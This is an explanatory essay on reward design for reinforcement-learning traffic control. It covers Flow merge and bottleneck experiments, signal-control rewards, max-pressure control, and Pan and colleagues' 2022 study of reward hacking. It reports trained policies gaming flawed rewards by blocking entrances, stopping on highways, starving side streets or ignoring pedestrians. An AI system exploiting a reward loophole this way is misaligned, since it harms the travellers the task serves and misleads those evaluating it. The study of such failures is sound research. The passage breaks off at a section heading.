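$$r = \frac{\max\left(\lVert v_d\mathbf{1}\rVert - \lVert v_d\mathbf{1} - v\rVert,\ 0\right)}{\lVert v_d\mathbf{1}\rVert} \;-\; \alpha\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{automated}}\max\left(h_{\max}-h_i,\ 0\right)$$

In the first term, *v* is the list of the current speeds of all *n* vehicles on the road, **1** is a list of *n* ones, and *v*_d is a high desired speed. The double bars denote the length of a vector, which is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The term equals 1 if everyone drives at the desired speed and 0 if everyone stands still. In between, it is close to average speed, but squaring makes large shortfalls count for more. For example, the term is 0.5 if all cars drive at half the desired speed, but 0.29 if half of them drive at the desired speed and the rest are stopped, even though the average speed is the same.

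The second term subtracts a penalty, weighted by α, whenever the gap *h*ᵢ in front of an automated vehicle is shorter than a set distance *h*_max. It was meant to discourage the dense traffic in which stop-and-go waves form. A car on a ring can lengthen its gap only by shortening another car's, but on an open road every gap can grow if fewer cars are let in.

Writing about the street grid, Vinitsky points out that the squaring gives this reward some fairness, since more equal speeds score higher. This applies only to the vehicles in the list *v*, which excludes cars that haven't yet entered the simulated road because they have no speed to record.

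The benchmarks judged trained policies by a simpler measure for each task: delay on the grid, outflow (the number of vehicles leaving per hour) at the bottleneck, and plain average speed on the figure eight and the merge. At the merge, with one in ten highway vehicles automated, the best of the four algorithms reached 14.95 m/s, against 7.39 m/s for human driving. Those results do not show how many vehicles got through.

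### A blocked roundabout entrance

Jang, Remer and colleagues (2018) ran into the problem in *Simulation to Scaled City* while training two automated cars at a small roundabout. Each car led a group of vehicles, one entering from the north and the other from the west. When the reward consisted only of the speed term from the Flow reward, the policy learned to block one entrance so that traffic on the other route could travel very fast. The reward did not count vehicles that the simulator had not yet been able to place on the blocked road, so keeping them out did not lower it.

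Jang and colleagues added two penalties:

$$r = \text{speed term} \;-\; 1.5\times(\text{vehicles at exactly 0 m/s}) \;-\; (\text{vehicles at 0.3 m/s or less})$$

A stationary vehicle incurs both penalties, which together subtract 2.5 from the reward at every step. Higher speeds elsewhere cannot make up for this, because the speed term never exceeds 1. With this reward, the western car learned to slow down early, let the northern group merge, and then accelerate.

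The two penalties addressed only one symptom. Vehicles outside the network still did not count toward the reward, and an automated car creeping along at 0.4 m/s would have held them back without incurring either penalty. The penalties also discouraged useful stops, such as those at a ramp meter that holds cars to keep a motorway flowing. The good policy and the bad one both held back one stream of traffic to benefit the other, but they differed in how long the wait was and how many people it affected, and the speed term measured neither.

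Jang and colleagues then ran their policies on 1:25 scale cars in a model city at the University of Delaware. A policy trained without added noise sometimes caused collisions. One trained with random errors in its observations and actions behaved well, but its results show that average speed can be a poor guide even when the policy is good. Compared with driving without the policy, average travel time fell from 15.71 to 14.81 seconds and the longest trip from 23.99 to 18.68 seconds, yet average speed also fell, from 0.26 to 0.23 m/s. The cars covered the same routes with and without the policy, so total distance divided by total time should have risen. The reported speed probably gave each moment equal weight, regardless of how many cars were on the road. The comparison rests on three trials with the policy and one without it.

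### The merge experiment

*Scalable Multiagent Driving Policies For Reducing Traffic Congestion* (Cui, Macke et al., 2021) directly tested whether a policy could raise average speed by keeping vehicles from entering the road. It used a version of the Flow merge with 600 m of single-lane highway, a 200 m ramp, and 100 m of road after the two join. Target inflows were 2,000 vehicles/h on the highway, 10% of them automated and evenly spaced, and 200 human-driven vehicles/h on the ramp. One policy controlled up to five automated vehicles at once.

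The simulator can add a vehicle only if there is room for it, so an automated car that slows down just after entering reduces the number of vehicles that enter behind it.

Cui and colleagues compared two measures over a run of *T* steps:

$$\text{average speed} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\frac{1}{n_t}\sum_{i=1}^{n_t} v_{i,t}, \qquad \text{outflow} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} O_t$$

Here *n*ₜ is the number of vehicles on the road at step *t*, *v*ᵢ,ₜ is the speed of vehicle *i*, and *O*ₜ is the number that leave during the step. The speed formula averages over vehicles first and then over time, which favours an empty road. Suppose 40 cars travel at 5 m/s for ten seconds, and then 4 cars travel at 20 m/s for ten seconds. The formula gives 12.5 m/s, whereas Edie's definition, the total distance travelled by all vehicles divided by their total travel time, gives 6.4 m/s.

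They trained one policy on average speed, one on outflow and one on the original Flow reward, and ran each 100 times:

| Trained to maximise | Average speed (m/s) | Vehicles in per hour | Vehicles out per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (human driving) | 7.27 | 1,725 | 1,558 |
| Average speed | 19.34 | 1,408 | 1,379 |
| Original Flow reward | 18.95 | 1,769 | 1,725 |
| Outflow | 16.21 | 1,865 | 1,804 |

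The policy trained on average speed produced the fastest traffic and the fewest completed trips. Traffic moved more than two and a half times as fast as with human drivers, but outflow was 11% lower. In each 1,000-second run, about 611 vehicles were due to enter the road. The simulator could not place about 220 of them under the speed-trained policy, compared with about 132 with human drivers.

The original Flow reward did much better than plain average speed. Its policy was nearly as fast as the one trained on average speed, and it still let through 11% more vehicles than human driving did. The squared shortfalls and the gap penalty may explain this, but Cui and colleagues did not test the two terms separately. The experiment is therefore strong evidence against average speed as a measure of traffic on an open road, but weaker evidence against the reward that earlier researchers had used.

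For each reward, Cui and colleagues trained three policies and kept the one that collected the most reward. The 100 runs therefore show that the results don't depend on when particular cars arrived, but not how often training would find the same behaviour.

### Why the measures agree when inflow is fixed

Cui and colleagues remark that with constant inflow, ranking policies by average speed, by outflow or by delay would give the same order. The reason is the one that makes minimising total time spent a matter of early exits: a policy that can't affect how many vehicles get onto the road can only save time by getting them out sooner. That raises outflow and reduces delay. The vehicles also cover at least as much distance in less time, so their average speed goes up. (The averaging formula above can still reorder close cases.)

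On an open road, the policy can also affect how many vehicles get on. Let *D*(*t*) be the number of vehicles that have arrived wanting to use the road by time *t*, *A*(*t*) the number that have got onto it, and *E*(*t*) the number that have left, all counted from the start of a run on an empty road. The total time that vehicles spend on the road during a run of length *H* is

$$\int_0^H \left[A(t)-E(t)\right]dt$$

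The policy can now reduce this total by keeping *A* low, which means letting fewer vehicles in. Speed and delay on the road both improve, but outflow falls. The delay figure is wrong because it starts the clock when a vehicle enters the road and not when its driver arrives at the back of the queue. Adding the *D* − *A* vehicles still waiting outside fixes this:

$$\int_0^H \left[(D-A)+(A-E)\right]dt=\int_0^H \left[D(t)-E(t)\right]dt$$

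*A* no longer appears, so holding vehicles at the entrance helps only if it gets vehicles out of the exit sooner, which is exactly when a planner would want to hold them.

Assuming that vehicles arrived and left at steady rates, this sum for Cui and colleagues' results is about 25 vehicle-hours per run for human driving, 32 for the policy trained on average speed, 18 for the one trained on the original Flow reward and 15 for the one trained on outflow. The policy trained on average speed produced the fastest traffic in the table, but counting the queue outside, it wasted more time than human driving. Ranking the four by this sum gives the same order as ranking them by outflow.

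### Testing outflow as a reward

The Flow bottleneck had used outflow as a reward three years before Cui and colleagues proposed it for open networks in general in 2021. They argued that delaying vehicles at the entrance eventually reduces the number that exit, which lowers the reward. At the speeds the trained policies reached, a car takes about 45 seconds to drive through the small merge, so a 1,000-second run records nearly all of that reduction, though it may not on a long road.

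Their second road had the shape of part of Interstate 696 in Michigan, simplified to one lane, with 3.1 km before the merge and 5.1 km after it. The trip takes more than eight minutes at the speed of the human-driven traffic there, and the run was still under 17 minutes. A vehicle kept out during the second half of the run could not have reached the exit before the run ended, so keeping it out would not have changed the measured outflow.

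Training with the outflow reward on this whole network, with up to 30 automated cars, produced an outflow of 367 vehicles/h, compared with 937 for human driving. Only 562 vehicles/h entered the network, compared with 2,185 for human driving. However, average speed was 19.57 m/s, higher than the human drivers' 16.27 m/s. This result looks just like the manipulation on the small merge, although this policy was not rewarded for speed.

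Comparing each trained policy with human driving on the measure it was trained to maximise shows that the two cases have different causes. On the small merge, the speed-trained policy was much faster than human driving but had lower outflow, so training had worked and the measure was at fault. On I-696, the outflow-trained policy had 61% lower outflow than human driving, though its average speed was 20% higher and would have looked like an improvement on its own. Here the reward was correctly very low, but training had failed to find a better policy.

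Cui and colleagues give three reasons for the failure. First, the number of possible combinations of actions grows exponentially with the number of controlled cars. Second, the reward is noisy because most vehicles on a long road are far from the merge and hardly respond to what the policy does there. Third, the reward arrives late. A car released at the merge needs about five minutes to reach the end of the road, and with a discount factor of 0.99 per half-second step, its exit counts for only about a quarter of one per cent as much as an immediate reward. On the small merge, where the exit is 100 m away, the figure is nearly 90%.

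They got round this by applying control only in a window around the junction, about the size of the small merge, and letting the automated cars drive like humans everywhere else. A policy trained on the small merge with the outflow reward then achieved 1,017 vehicles/h on I-696, 9% more than human driving, with slightly higher speeds and almost the same inflow. A new policy trained within the window achieved 1,013, not a significant difference. Policies trained on the original Flow reward reached only 923 and 928, slightly below human driving, so the choice of measure mattered again once the task was small enough to learn.

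### When leaving the road ends the reward

A single policy that controls every automated car needs constant communication between the cars. Letting each car act on what its own sensors detect is more practical, but then each car needs its own reward, and the rewards normally stop when it leaves the simulation. Vinitsky, Lichtle and colleagues (2020) analysed the effect of this cutoff in *Optimizing Mixed Autonomy Traffic Flow With Decentralized Autonomous Vehicles and Multi-Agent RL*. They used a bottleneck where four lanes narrow to two and then to one, and gave every automated car the same reward, the number of vehicles that had just left.

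They illustrate the problem with two cars at a bottleneck, each of which can go or wait. If both go, they cause congestion, and each earns 1. If one goes and the other waits, traffic flows well and the outflow is worth 2 to both. But the car that goes has left the road and never collects its 2:

| This car | Other car goes | Other car waits |
|---|---|---|
| Goes | 1 | 0 (2 if rewards continued after exit) |
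| Waits | 2 | 0 |

A car never earns less by waiting than by going, and sometimes earns more. Both cars can therefore wait forever, even though they share a reward that fully reflects the common good. If rewards continued after a car exits, a car would earn 2 by going while the other waits, and the deadlock would disappear.

Rewarding cars after they leave would fix the incentive, but it would make learning harder because the rewards would also depend on traffic the cars no longer influence. Vinitsky and colleagues instead sent each departing car back to the entrance during training, so that its earlier driving could still affect its reward. They turned this off for the tests in case the policy had learned to exploit the loop.

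The trained cars acted as moving traffic signals, pausing before the bottleneck to keep it from clogging. With demand at 3,500 vehicles/h, outflow rose from about 1,550 vehicles/h to about 1,820 with 5% of vehicles automated and about 2,030 with 40%, in the version with the most information about surrounding traffic. At 40%, outflow matched that of a traffic signal installed at the same place. These results assumed that nobody could change lanes. When Vinitsky and colleagues allowed lane changes, much of the gain at low shares of automation disappeared because human drivers switched to whichever lane was moving.

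Cui and colleagues met a similar difficulty on their small merge when they gave each automated car its own reward. A car's effect on outflow mostly appears after it has gone, so they could not use outflow directly. They built the reward from other parts. While car *i* is on the road, it receives at each step

$$r_i = -\eta_1 + \eta_2\,\frac{\text{average speed of all vehicles}}{\text{maximum speed}}, \qquad \eta_1+\eta_2=1$$

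and in some versions it receives a bonus of 20 on leaving. The first part is individual, a fixed charge for each moment the car spends on the road. The second is shared by everyone.

With only the shared part (η₁ = 0, η₂ = 1) and no bonus, outflow fell to 271 vehicles/h, about a sixth of the figure for human driving. Videos showed an automated car stopping on the highway so that vehicles from the ramp could merge at full speed. Average speed was only 1.54 m/s, far below human driving, so anyone judging the policy by that measure would also have rejected it, even though the behaviour resembles the earlier speed manipulation.

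The reward was flawed because a car collects its share at every step until it leaves. Its total therefore depends on speed multiplied by time on the road, and driving faster shortens that time. Ignoring the discount factor, staying for a whole run with traffic averaging 1.54 m/s earns roughly twice as much as driving straight through with traffic at 16 m/s. With the discount factor of 0.998 that Cui and colleagues used here, staying earns only about 60% as much. Stopping was therefore probably not the best policy even under this reward. Cui and colleagues describe it as a local optimum, meaning that small changes make the policy worse although a better one exists. The badly designed reward led training to this policy, and weak optimisation then failed to find a better one.

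Either of two changes was enough to get the cars moving:

| Individual weight η₁ | Shared weight η₂ | Exit bonus | Vehicles out per hour | Average speed (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | none | 271 | 1.54 |
| 0 | 1 | 20 | 1,745 | 13.11 |
| 1 | 0 | none | 1,750 | 16.01 |
| 1 | 0 | 20 | 1,772 | 15.91 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | none | 1,622 | 13.99 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 20 | 1,791 | 15.91 |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 20 | 1,797 | 16.03 |
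| 0.5 | 0.5 | 20 | 1,750 | 15.59 |

When the individual weight is larger than the shared one, a car gets a negative reward for each step on the road, even in fast traffic, so it always does better by leaving. With the shared part alone, the reward for each step is positive, and only the bonus encourages the car to leave.

Cars rewarded only for saving their own time still raised total outflow by 12% over human driving. Including a small shared component in the reward, along with a bonus, added about another 3%, matching the result of the single policy that controlled all the cars. The differences among the better mixes are too small to rely on. Results varied a lot during training, and the 0.9–0.1 mix without a bonus did worse than the purely individual reward.

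### What outflow leaves out

Later studies of open roads used several measures, not only outflow. Yan and Wu (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning for Mixed Autonomy Intersections*, judged their policies by throughput. With a third to a half of the vehicles controlled, the policies came close to the maximum throughput at simulated junctions, without extra terms to guide training. *Learning a Robust Multiagent Driving Policy for Traffic Congestion Reduction* (2021) reports both outflow and average speed for road merges, and uses average speed as a proxy for the average driver's delay on the simulated road. Reporting both is sensible because a policy that keeps vehicles off the road will reduce outflow.

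The goal of *A Multi-Agent Rollout Approach for Highway Bottleneck Decongestion in Mixed Autonomy* (2024) is to minimise travel costs for all vehicles in the network, but its reward is the average speed of only those inside a control zone. A queue that forms upstream of the zone would not lower that reward. The range of simulated roads also grew, from a handful of layouts in the Flow benchmarks to the 444 scenarios from 20 countries that Xiao, Wang and colleagues released in *Optimizing Efficiency of Mixed Traffic through Reinforcement Learning* (2025).

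Outflow is a better measure than average speed for an open road, but it counts vehicles without showing which road they came from. In Cui and colleagues' merge, demand was 2,000 vehicles/h on the highway and 200 on the ramp. The best policy's outflow of 1,804 vehicles/h could have included most of the ramp traffic or none of it, because highway demand alone exceeded that figure. Total waiting time would not show how the delay was shared either, because one person waiting an hour adds as much to it as sixty people waiting a minute each.

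Cui and colleagues mention that one could instead minimise the longest delay of any vehicle, so that nobody is left stranded, but they chose to focus on outflow. Vinitsky reports that in the earlier Flow benchmarks one algorithm, a random search over simple policies, learned to block a lane at the bottleneck. Fewer cars merged, so conflicts fell and outflow rose, but the drivers in the blocked lane were held up. Reporting outflow separately for each lane or entrance would reveal this, as would reporting the longest trip time, which Jang and colleagues did for their roundabout.

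## Rewards for learned traffic signals: queues, delay, pressure and emissions

Traffic signals have to make some people wait, and engineers have traditionally timed them to keep the average wait short. In 1958 Webster published a formula for the average delay at signals with fixed timings, using research from Britain's Road Research Laboratory. Santos, Seco and Neves (2010) give it for one approach to a junction:

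$$d = \frac{C(1-\lambda)^2}{2(1-\lambda x)} + \frac{x^2}{2q(1-x)} - 0.65\left(\frac{C}{q^2}\right)^{1/3}x^{\,2+5\lambda}$$

Here *C* is the length of the signal cycle in seconds, λ is the share of the cycle that is green, and *q* is the number of vehicles arriving per second. The degree of saturation *x* is arrivals per cycle divided by the most vehicles that can get through in one cycle. The first term is the delay if vehicles arrive at even intervals. The second adds the delay from queues that form because vehicles arrive at random, and the third is an empirical correction.

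Suppose an approach has 30 seconds of green in a 60-second cycle, and 1,800 cars an hour can cross during green, so the approach can serve 900 cars an hour. If 720 cars arrive each hour, the average delay is about 18 seconds, but if 855 arrive, it is about 47 seconds. The second term grows without limit as *x* approaches 1, so the formula applies only below saturation.

Junction-analysis software throughout the world includes delay models of this kind, according to *Traffic Flow at Signalized Intersections*. *Optimal Cycle-Length Formulas for Intersections With or Without Transit Signal Priority* describes Webster's timings as intended to minimise car delay at isolated junctions. These timings make no allowance for bus priority.

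### Substitutes for delay

A learned controller chooses every few seconds which approach gets a green light. Nobody knows the full delay to a trip until the trip ends, perhaps several junctions later, and by then many other decisions have affected it. So have things outside the controller's influence, such as how congested the roads already were. Schumacher, Adriano and Giese (2023), in *Challenges in Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning-based Traffic Signal Control*, regard travel time as an ineffective reward for these reasons. Researchers usually reward something they can measure at the junction straight away:

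| Reward | What the controller receives | How it can improve while travellers lose |
|---|---|---|
| Queue length | Minus the number of stopped vehicles | Creeping cars don't count, and a driver stuck for an hour counts the same as one who has just stopped |
| Change in cumulative waiting time | The fall in the total wait so far of vehicles now at the junction | Long waits earn back their penalty once the vehicles leave |
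| Vehicles served | The number that cross | A car counts the same after a wait of ten seconds or ten minutes |
| Pressure | Minus the difference between the queues before and after the junction | Long queues on both sides cancel out |
| Stops or braking | Minus the number of stops or the amount of braking | A car at a very long red light stops only once |
| Emissions | Minus the CO₂ that vehicles emit | Putting lorries first can cut emissions while people in cars wait longer |

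Over a run, queue length adds up to the total waiting time, but the change in cumulative waiting time behaves differently. If *W*ₜ is the total at step *t*, the rewards over a run of *T* steps add up to

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}(W_t - W_{t+1}) = W_0 - W_T$$

If a junction is empty at the start and at the end, the total reward is therefore zero, however long people waited in between. Discounting restores some of the penalty, because the reward for releasing a car comes later than the penalty for making it wait.

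### Max-pressure control

The pressure reward comes from max-pressure control, a fixed rule that requires no training. Max-pressure control began as a method for routing data through radio networks, and researchers including Pravin Varaiya adapted it to traffic signals. *A Review of Max-Pressure Traffic Signal Control Algorithms* (Al Asif, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes three steps that the controller repeats at each decision.

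1. For each movement from an approach *l* to a road *m*, take the number of vehicles queueing to make it, *x*(*l*,*m*), and subtract the queue on the road ahead. That queue is an average over the turns *p* at the next junction, weighted by the share *r*(*m*,*p*) of drivers who make each turn:

$$w(l,m) = x(l,m) - \sum_p r(m,p)\,x(m,p)$$

2. For each phase, meaning a set of movements that can have green together, multiply each *w* by the rate at which that movement's vehicles cross on green, and add up the results.
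3. Give green to the phase with the largest total.

Suppose 14 cars are waiting on a main road and 4 are queueing on the road ahead, a difference of 10. A side street has 3 cars waiting and a clear road ahead, a difference of 3. If cars cross at the same rate from both, the main road gets the green. If the queue ahead of the main road grew to 14, its difference would fall to zero and the side street would go first, so the rule avoids sending cars into a jam.

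Varaiya proved in 2013 that this rule has a property called maximum stability. If some signal plan could serve the demand with capacity to spare, then max-pressure keeps the long-run average number of queueing vehicles below a finite limit, without needing to know the demand in advance.

The proof uses the sum of the squares of all the queue lengths. Moving one car from a queue of length *a* to one of length *b* changes that sum by −2(*a* − *b*) + 2, so the largest differences give the largest reductions. Varaiya showed that the expected change per step is at most *k* − ε|*X*|, where |*X*| measures the size of the queues and *k* and ε are positive constants. The sum therefore tends to fall whenever |*X*| exceeds *k*/ε, and the long-run average of |*X*| can't exceed *k*/ε.

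The theorem assumes that queues take up no space, so a full road never blocks the junction behind it. It also assumes that each turn has its own queue and that drivers turn in fixed proportions. Real drivers can change their routes when delays change. Al Asif and colleagues cite a small theoretical network where drivers did this, and subtracting the queue ahead increased delay at one junction without reducing it at the other.

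In 2019 Wei and colleagues used pressure as the reward for a learned controller, PressLight. Mundane, Manoharan and Singh (2026), in *Momentum Based Reward Design for Low Emission Traffic Signal Control*, object that this reward targets throughput and ignores other measures. Varaiya's guarantee applies to the max-pressure rule, not to a neural network trained on pressure. *A Survey on Traffic Signal Control Methods* (2019) describes max-pressure as aiming to balance queues between neighbouring junctions, but two long queues can be as well balanced as two short ones. This weakness is clear from the reward's definition, though the comparisons described below did not test it.

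### Three cars on a side street

Now suppose new cars keep arriving on the main road, so its difference stays at ten. The calculation doesn't include waiting time, so the side street's total stays at three and its three drivers never get a green light. This is consistent with the theorem because a queue of three is still finite.

Their wait would end if more traffic arrived on the side street. If another car arrives every two minutes, the queue reaches 11 after 16 minutes and the signal changes. The risk of a long wait is therefore highest on the quietest streets.

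*Transit-MP* (2025) defines queue starvation as what happens when a movement has vehicles waiting but never gets a green light again. This can happen when a controller receives data only from connected vehicles, because a queue with no connected vehicles looks empty to it. A version of the controller that adds historical data has zero probability of starvation, as long as the network can serve the demand.

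Al Asif and colleagues describe several fixes for ordinary max-pressure:

- One version replaces queue length with the time that the first vehicle in line has spent in the network. In the example, the side street gets green once its first car has been there longer than the main road's first car.
- Liu and Gayah (2023) use the total delay of all vehicles on the approach. Three stopped cars add three seconds to it every second. This version has no proof of stability.
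- Cyclic versions serve the phases in a fixed order, usually with a minimum green for each. Anderson, Pumir and colleagues, in *Stability and implementation of a cycle-based max pressure controller*, proved stability for one such version under slightly stricter limits on demand. Cyclic versions generally cause more delay overall.
- Robbennolt and colleagues (2022) let the controller choose freely but limit how many decisions can pass before a phase gets its turn. In simulation this caused less delay than a cyclic version and reduced the excessive delays on low-demand approaches.

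*FairSCOSCA* (Riehl, Weiss and colleagues, 2026) compared delays for main-road and side-road drivers under max-pressure and under a model of SCOOT and SCATS, two adaptive systems that hundreds of cities use. The study simulated five junctions in Esslingen, Germany, with traffic from a weekday afternoon peak. With max-pressure, the median delay was 133 seconds for drivers who started on the main road and 164 seconds for those who started on side roads. With the SCOOT/SCATS model, the medians were 115 and 138 seconds. The longest delay in a run averaged 1,247 seconds with max-pressure and 878 seconds with the model.

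Riehl and colleagues' figures support a weaker claim than their conclusion that max-pressure neglects side roads excessively. The median delay was 24% longer for side-road drivers than for main-road drivers with max-pressure, and 19% longer with the SCOOT/SCATS model. In a separate breakdown, the longest max-pressure delays were on the main road. Max-pressure also did better than fixed timings on all four of the study's fairness measures. Side streets may have had enough traffic at rush hour to get regular green lights, so the simulation provides little evidence about quiet streets.

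Their own remedy gives the busiest phase less extra green time when vehicles on the other approaches have been waiting a long time. It cut the median delay from 138 to 129 seconds on the side roads and from 115 to 98 seconds on the main road, so the gap between them widened to 31 seconds.

### Rewards compared at one junction

In *Assessment of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning Traffic Signal Control*, Cabrejas Egea, Howell and colleagues (2020) trained controllers on different rewards in a simulation of a real junction in Greater Manchester, with traffic calibrated from three and a half months of sensor data. The controllers were deep Q-networks, neural networks that estimate the future reward from each possible action. The researchers trained ten controllers for each reward and kept the best, so the results reflect each reward's best performance more than its typical performance.

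Rewarding the number of vehicles served gave the worst results, with average waits of 28 to 56 seconds depending on demand. A standard British controller, which extends the green while vehicles keep arriving, gave average waits of 9 to 28 seconds. Rewarding average speed gave the best results, with average waits of 6 to 15 seconds. Rewarding the change in waiting time worked poorly in busy traffic, although earlier researchers had favoured rewards of this type.

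Average speed did badly at the highway merge because automated cars could keep other vehicles off the road. At a junction, queueing cars lower the average as long as the sensors can detect them, but if the queue stretched beyond the sensors, the average would again leave out waiting cars. The average can also favour a busy road. If 20 cars are moving at 50 km/h and two are waiting on a side street, the average is 45 km/h, and stopping the 20 to release the two would lower it. The Manchester results are averages over all vehicles, so they don't show whether this happened.

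Cabrejas Egea and Connaughton (2020), in *Assessment of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Modal Urban Traffic Control*, then added pedestrians to the same junction and compared 30 rewards. These are some of the average waits with normal traffic:

| Reward or controller | Vehicles (s) | Pedestrians (s) |
|---|---|---|
| Average speed and number of people waiting to cross | 7.9 | 14.8 |
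| Queue length | 7.9 | 16.5 |
| Waiting time, equal weights | 7.8 | 41.1 |
| Waiting time, 95% weight on pedestrians | 8.3 | 19.0 |
| Delay, equal weights | 6.4 | 849.5 |
| Delay, 95% weight on pedestrians | 7.9 | 26.2 |
| Vehicles and pedestrians served, equal weights | 18.7 | 23.6 |
| Vehicles and pedestrians served, 95% weight on pedestrians | 26.3 | 101.1 |
| Standard British controller | 10.6 | 38.4 |
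| Longest queue first | 6.9 | 196.1 |

The delay reward with equal weights gave vehicles the shortest waits but left pedestrians waiting for 14 minutes. Each run lasted 30 minutes, so if pedestrians arrived at a steady rate and never crossed, their average wait would be about 15 minutes. The pedestrian wait was also identical at all three levels of traffic, which suggests that the controller hardly ever gave pedestrians a green signal.

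This failure is documented, but it probably came more from training than from the reward. The reward included pedestrians' waiting time, so ignoring pedestrians forever should have scored badly. But the controller was trained to discount future rewards steeply. Its discount factor was 0.8 per decision, so a benefit ten decisions away counted for only about a tenth as much as an immediate one, and decisions could be 0.6 seconds apart.

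Changing the weights helped with some rewards and not others. With the delay reward, putting 95% of the weight on pedestrians cut their wait to 26 seconds. With the reward for people and vehicles served, the same weighting made pedestrians wait four times as long.

### A short average trip with few completed trips

Mundane and colleagues compared rewards at a simulated four-way junction in 1,000-second runs. Penalising waiting time gave the shortest average trip, 22.6 seconds, but only 381 vehicles got through and the average queue was 80. Their own reward gave an average trip of 41.9 seconds, but 664 vehicles got through and the average queue was 13.

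They do not explain why the worst queues came with the shortest average trips. The most likely reason is that the average covered only finished trips, so cars stuck at the junction didn't count. The number of vehicles served varied by only about one across three training runs, which would fit a controller that always favoured the same road. Here a misleading measure affected the evaluation as well as the training.

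Their own reward multiplies each vehicle's speed by its mass and averages the result. In the main experiment every mass is 1, so the reward is just average speed. In a second experiment with mixed traffic, a bus counts as much as eight cars, a lorry more than five, and a motorcycle less than a seventh of a car. This can help bus passengers, but an empty bus counts as much as a full one.

### Emissions as the reward

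Schumacher and colleagues tested whether a controller could learn to cut CO₂ when rewarded directly for doing so. They trained deep Q-networks at a simulated junction of two roads, in one-hour runs where the networks made a decision every five seconds. Traffic was steady in one scenario and rose to a temporary overload in the other.

The controller trained on CO₂ improved during the first run and then stopped. It ended with higher emissions than one trained on average speed. The CO₂ figure was a poor signal to learn from. The controller had no gap between reward and goal to exploit, because the two were the same here.

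Penalising braking had the opposite problem. Schumacher and colleagues measured the correlation between each reward and emissions across runs, which should be close to −1 for a good reward. It was −0.83 for speed and −0.36 for queue length, but +0.51 for braking, so emissions tended to rise as the braking reward improved. This may be because a car standing at a red light burns fuel without braking.

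An equal mix of the queue and braking rewards scored −0.89 and gave the lowest emissions. Neither reward worked well alone, but adding queue length to the speed reward made it worse. *Deep Reinforcement Learning-based Intelligent Traffic Signal Controls with Optimized CO2 emissions* (2023) also found that the best reward depended on the learning algorithm and the outcome measured. These results give designers little basis for predicting which mix will work at another junction.

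A max-pressure variant called Green-Pressure gives lorries and buses more weight than cars because they pollute more. In simulation it reduced emissions and total travel time. Al Asif and colleagues say its designers were concerned that it could reward people for driving dirtier vehicles. A shift to dirtier vehicles would take years to appear, and a simulation with a fixed mix of vehicles can't show it.

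### Buses, pedestrians and the longest wait

Several recent designs count people. *Human-Centric Traffic Signal Control for Equity* (2026) penalizes the number of people delayed at each moment, including bus passengers, car occupants and pedestrians. *OCC-MP* (2024) multiplies a movement's max-pressure weight by the average number of people in each waiting vehicle. If the side street's three vehicles are a bus with 40 people and two cars with one each, the average is 14 and the weight rises from 3 to 42. The main road's cars carry one person each, so its weight stays at 10 and the bus goes first. If the side street instead had three cars with one person each, its weight would stay at 3 and they would still wait. In simulations, buses became much faster and cars only slightly slower.

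A reward that counts people doesn't limit how long any one of them waits. The basic reward in *DeCoR* (2026) therefore multiplies the longest current wait by the length of the queue. Adding a penalty that rises exponentially reduced the longest wait by 31.8% for vehicles and 17.8% for pedestrians, compared with 21.6% and only 1% for a linear penalty.

Signal control can sometimes shorten waits for both drivers and pedestrians. In a simulation with twice the normal demand, the controller in *Joint Pedestrian and Vehicle Traffic Optimization in Urban Environments using Reinforcement Learning* (2025) cut average waits from the 42.6 seconds for vehicles and 6 seconds for pedestrians under conventional signals to 20.5 and 2 seconds. Al Asif and colleagues describe a max-pressure variant that must open a crossing once people have waited a set time. Shorter limits reduced pedestrian delay substantially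 but let fewer vehicles through.

Language models can now write rewards too. *Exploring the Roles of Large Language Models in Reshaping Transportation Systems* (2025) mentions their use for deciding when to hold buses. In *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* (2025), a model writes several candidate rewards as code, and the first tests check that the code runs and returns the right kind of output. A reward that left out pedestrians would pass those tests. *EvoSignal* (2026) uses a language model to design the signal-control program itself, with the advantage that an engineer can read it.

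### Signals on real streets

Cabrejas Egea and Connaughton report that some of their controllers later managed real traffic at the Manchester junction, but give no field measurements. The field results that Al Asif and colleagues describe come from fixed rules related to max-pressure. In one trial, such rules cut travel time by 4% compared with well-tuned fixed timings. In another, at seven junctions in India and Indonesia, they generally reduced delay.

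Reported gains from learned controllers are larger but come from simulation. *Evaluating the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning based Adaptive Traffic Signal Control* (2026) reports average delays 11–32% lower, depending on the movement, than under an optimised version of the commonly used vehicle-triggered control. *Systematic Analyses of Reinforcement Learning Controllers in Signalized Urban Corridors* (2026) lists unexpected demand and unfamiliar road networks as unsolved problems for practical use.

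The severe failures described here, including the 14-minute pedestrian wait, also occurred in simulation. On real streets, a safety layer could prevent some of them regardless of the reward. The simulated Manchester signals had minimum green times, but the controller could extend a green indefinitely. A maximum wait at the crossing would have let pedestrians across without any change to the reward.

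## Stronger optimisation of a flawed traffic reward: the 2022 experiments

In 2022, Pan and colleagues tested whether policies become more likely to find loopholes in a reward as they get better at maximising it. They trained policies of many sizes on deliberately flawed rewards in four simulated settings: traffic, pandemic lockdowns, insulin dosing for people with diabetes, and an Atari video game. In five of the nine cases, more capable policies did worse on the true objective. The decline was sudden in four of those five cases, and three of those four were in traffic.

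### Two roads and one controller

The traffic experiments used Flow's merge and bottleneck networks. The bottleneck runs had one to four automated cars and 10 to 20 human-driven ones.

A single policy set the accelerations of all the automated cars, and its inputs covered only the traffic immediately around them. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) reuses the merge and reports that the policy receives 50 numbers and returns ten accelerations at each of 300 steps, so it has five numbers for each of ten cars. If an automated car stops on the ramp, the policy's inputs describe the car directly behind it but not the human-driven cars further back in the queue.

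The training algorithm was proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard method that uses two neural networks. The actor sets the accelerations, and the critic estimates how much reward will follow from the current traffic. PPO makes an action more likely if it earned more than that estimate and less likely if it earned less, while limiting how much the actor can change in one update. It does this whether the reward came from better driving or from a loophole.

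The true objective combined short commutes with gentle acceleration, which stood in for low emissions. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, list its terms for the merge as commute time, acceleration and the gap to the car ahead, with weights of 1, 1 and 0.1. The best-known faulty reward is identical except that it uses average speed instead of commute time.

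### Three kinds of error

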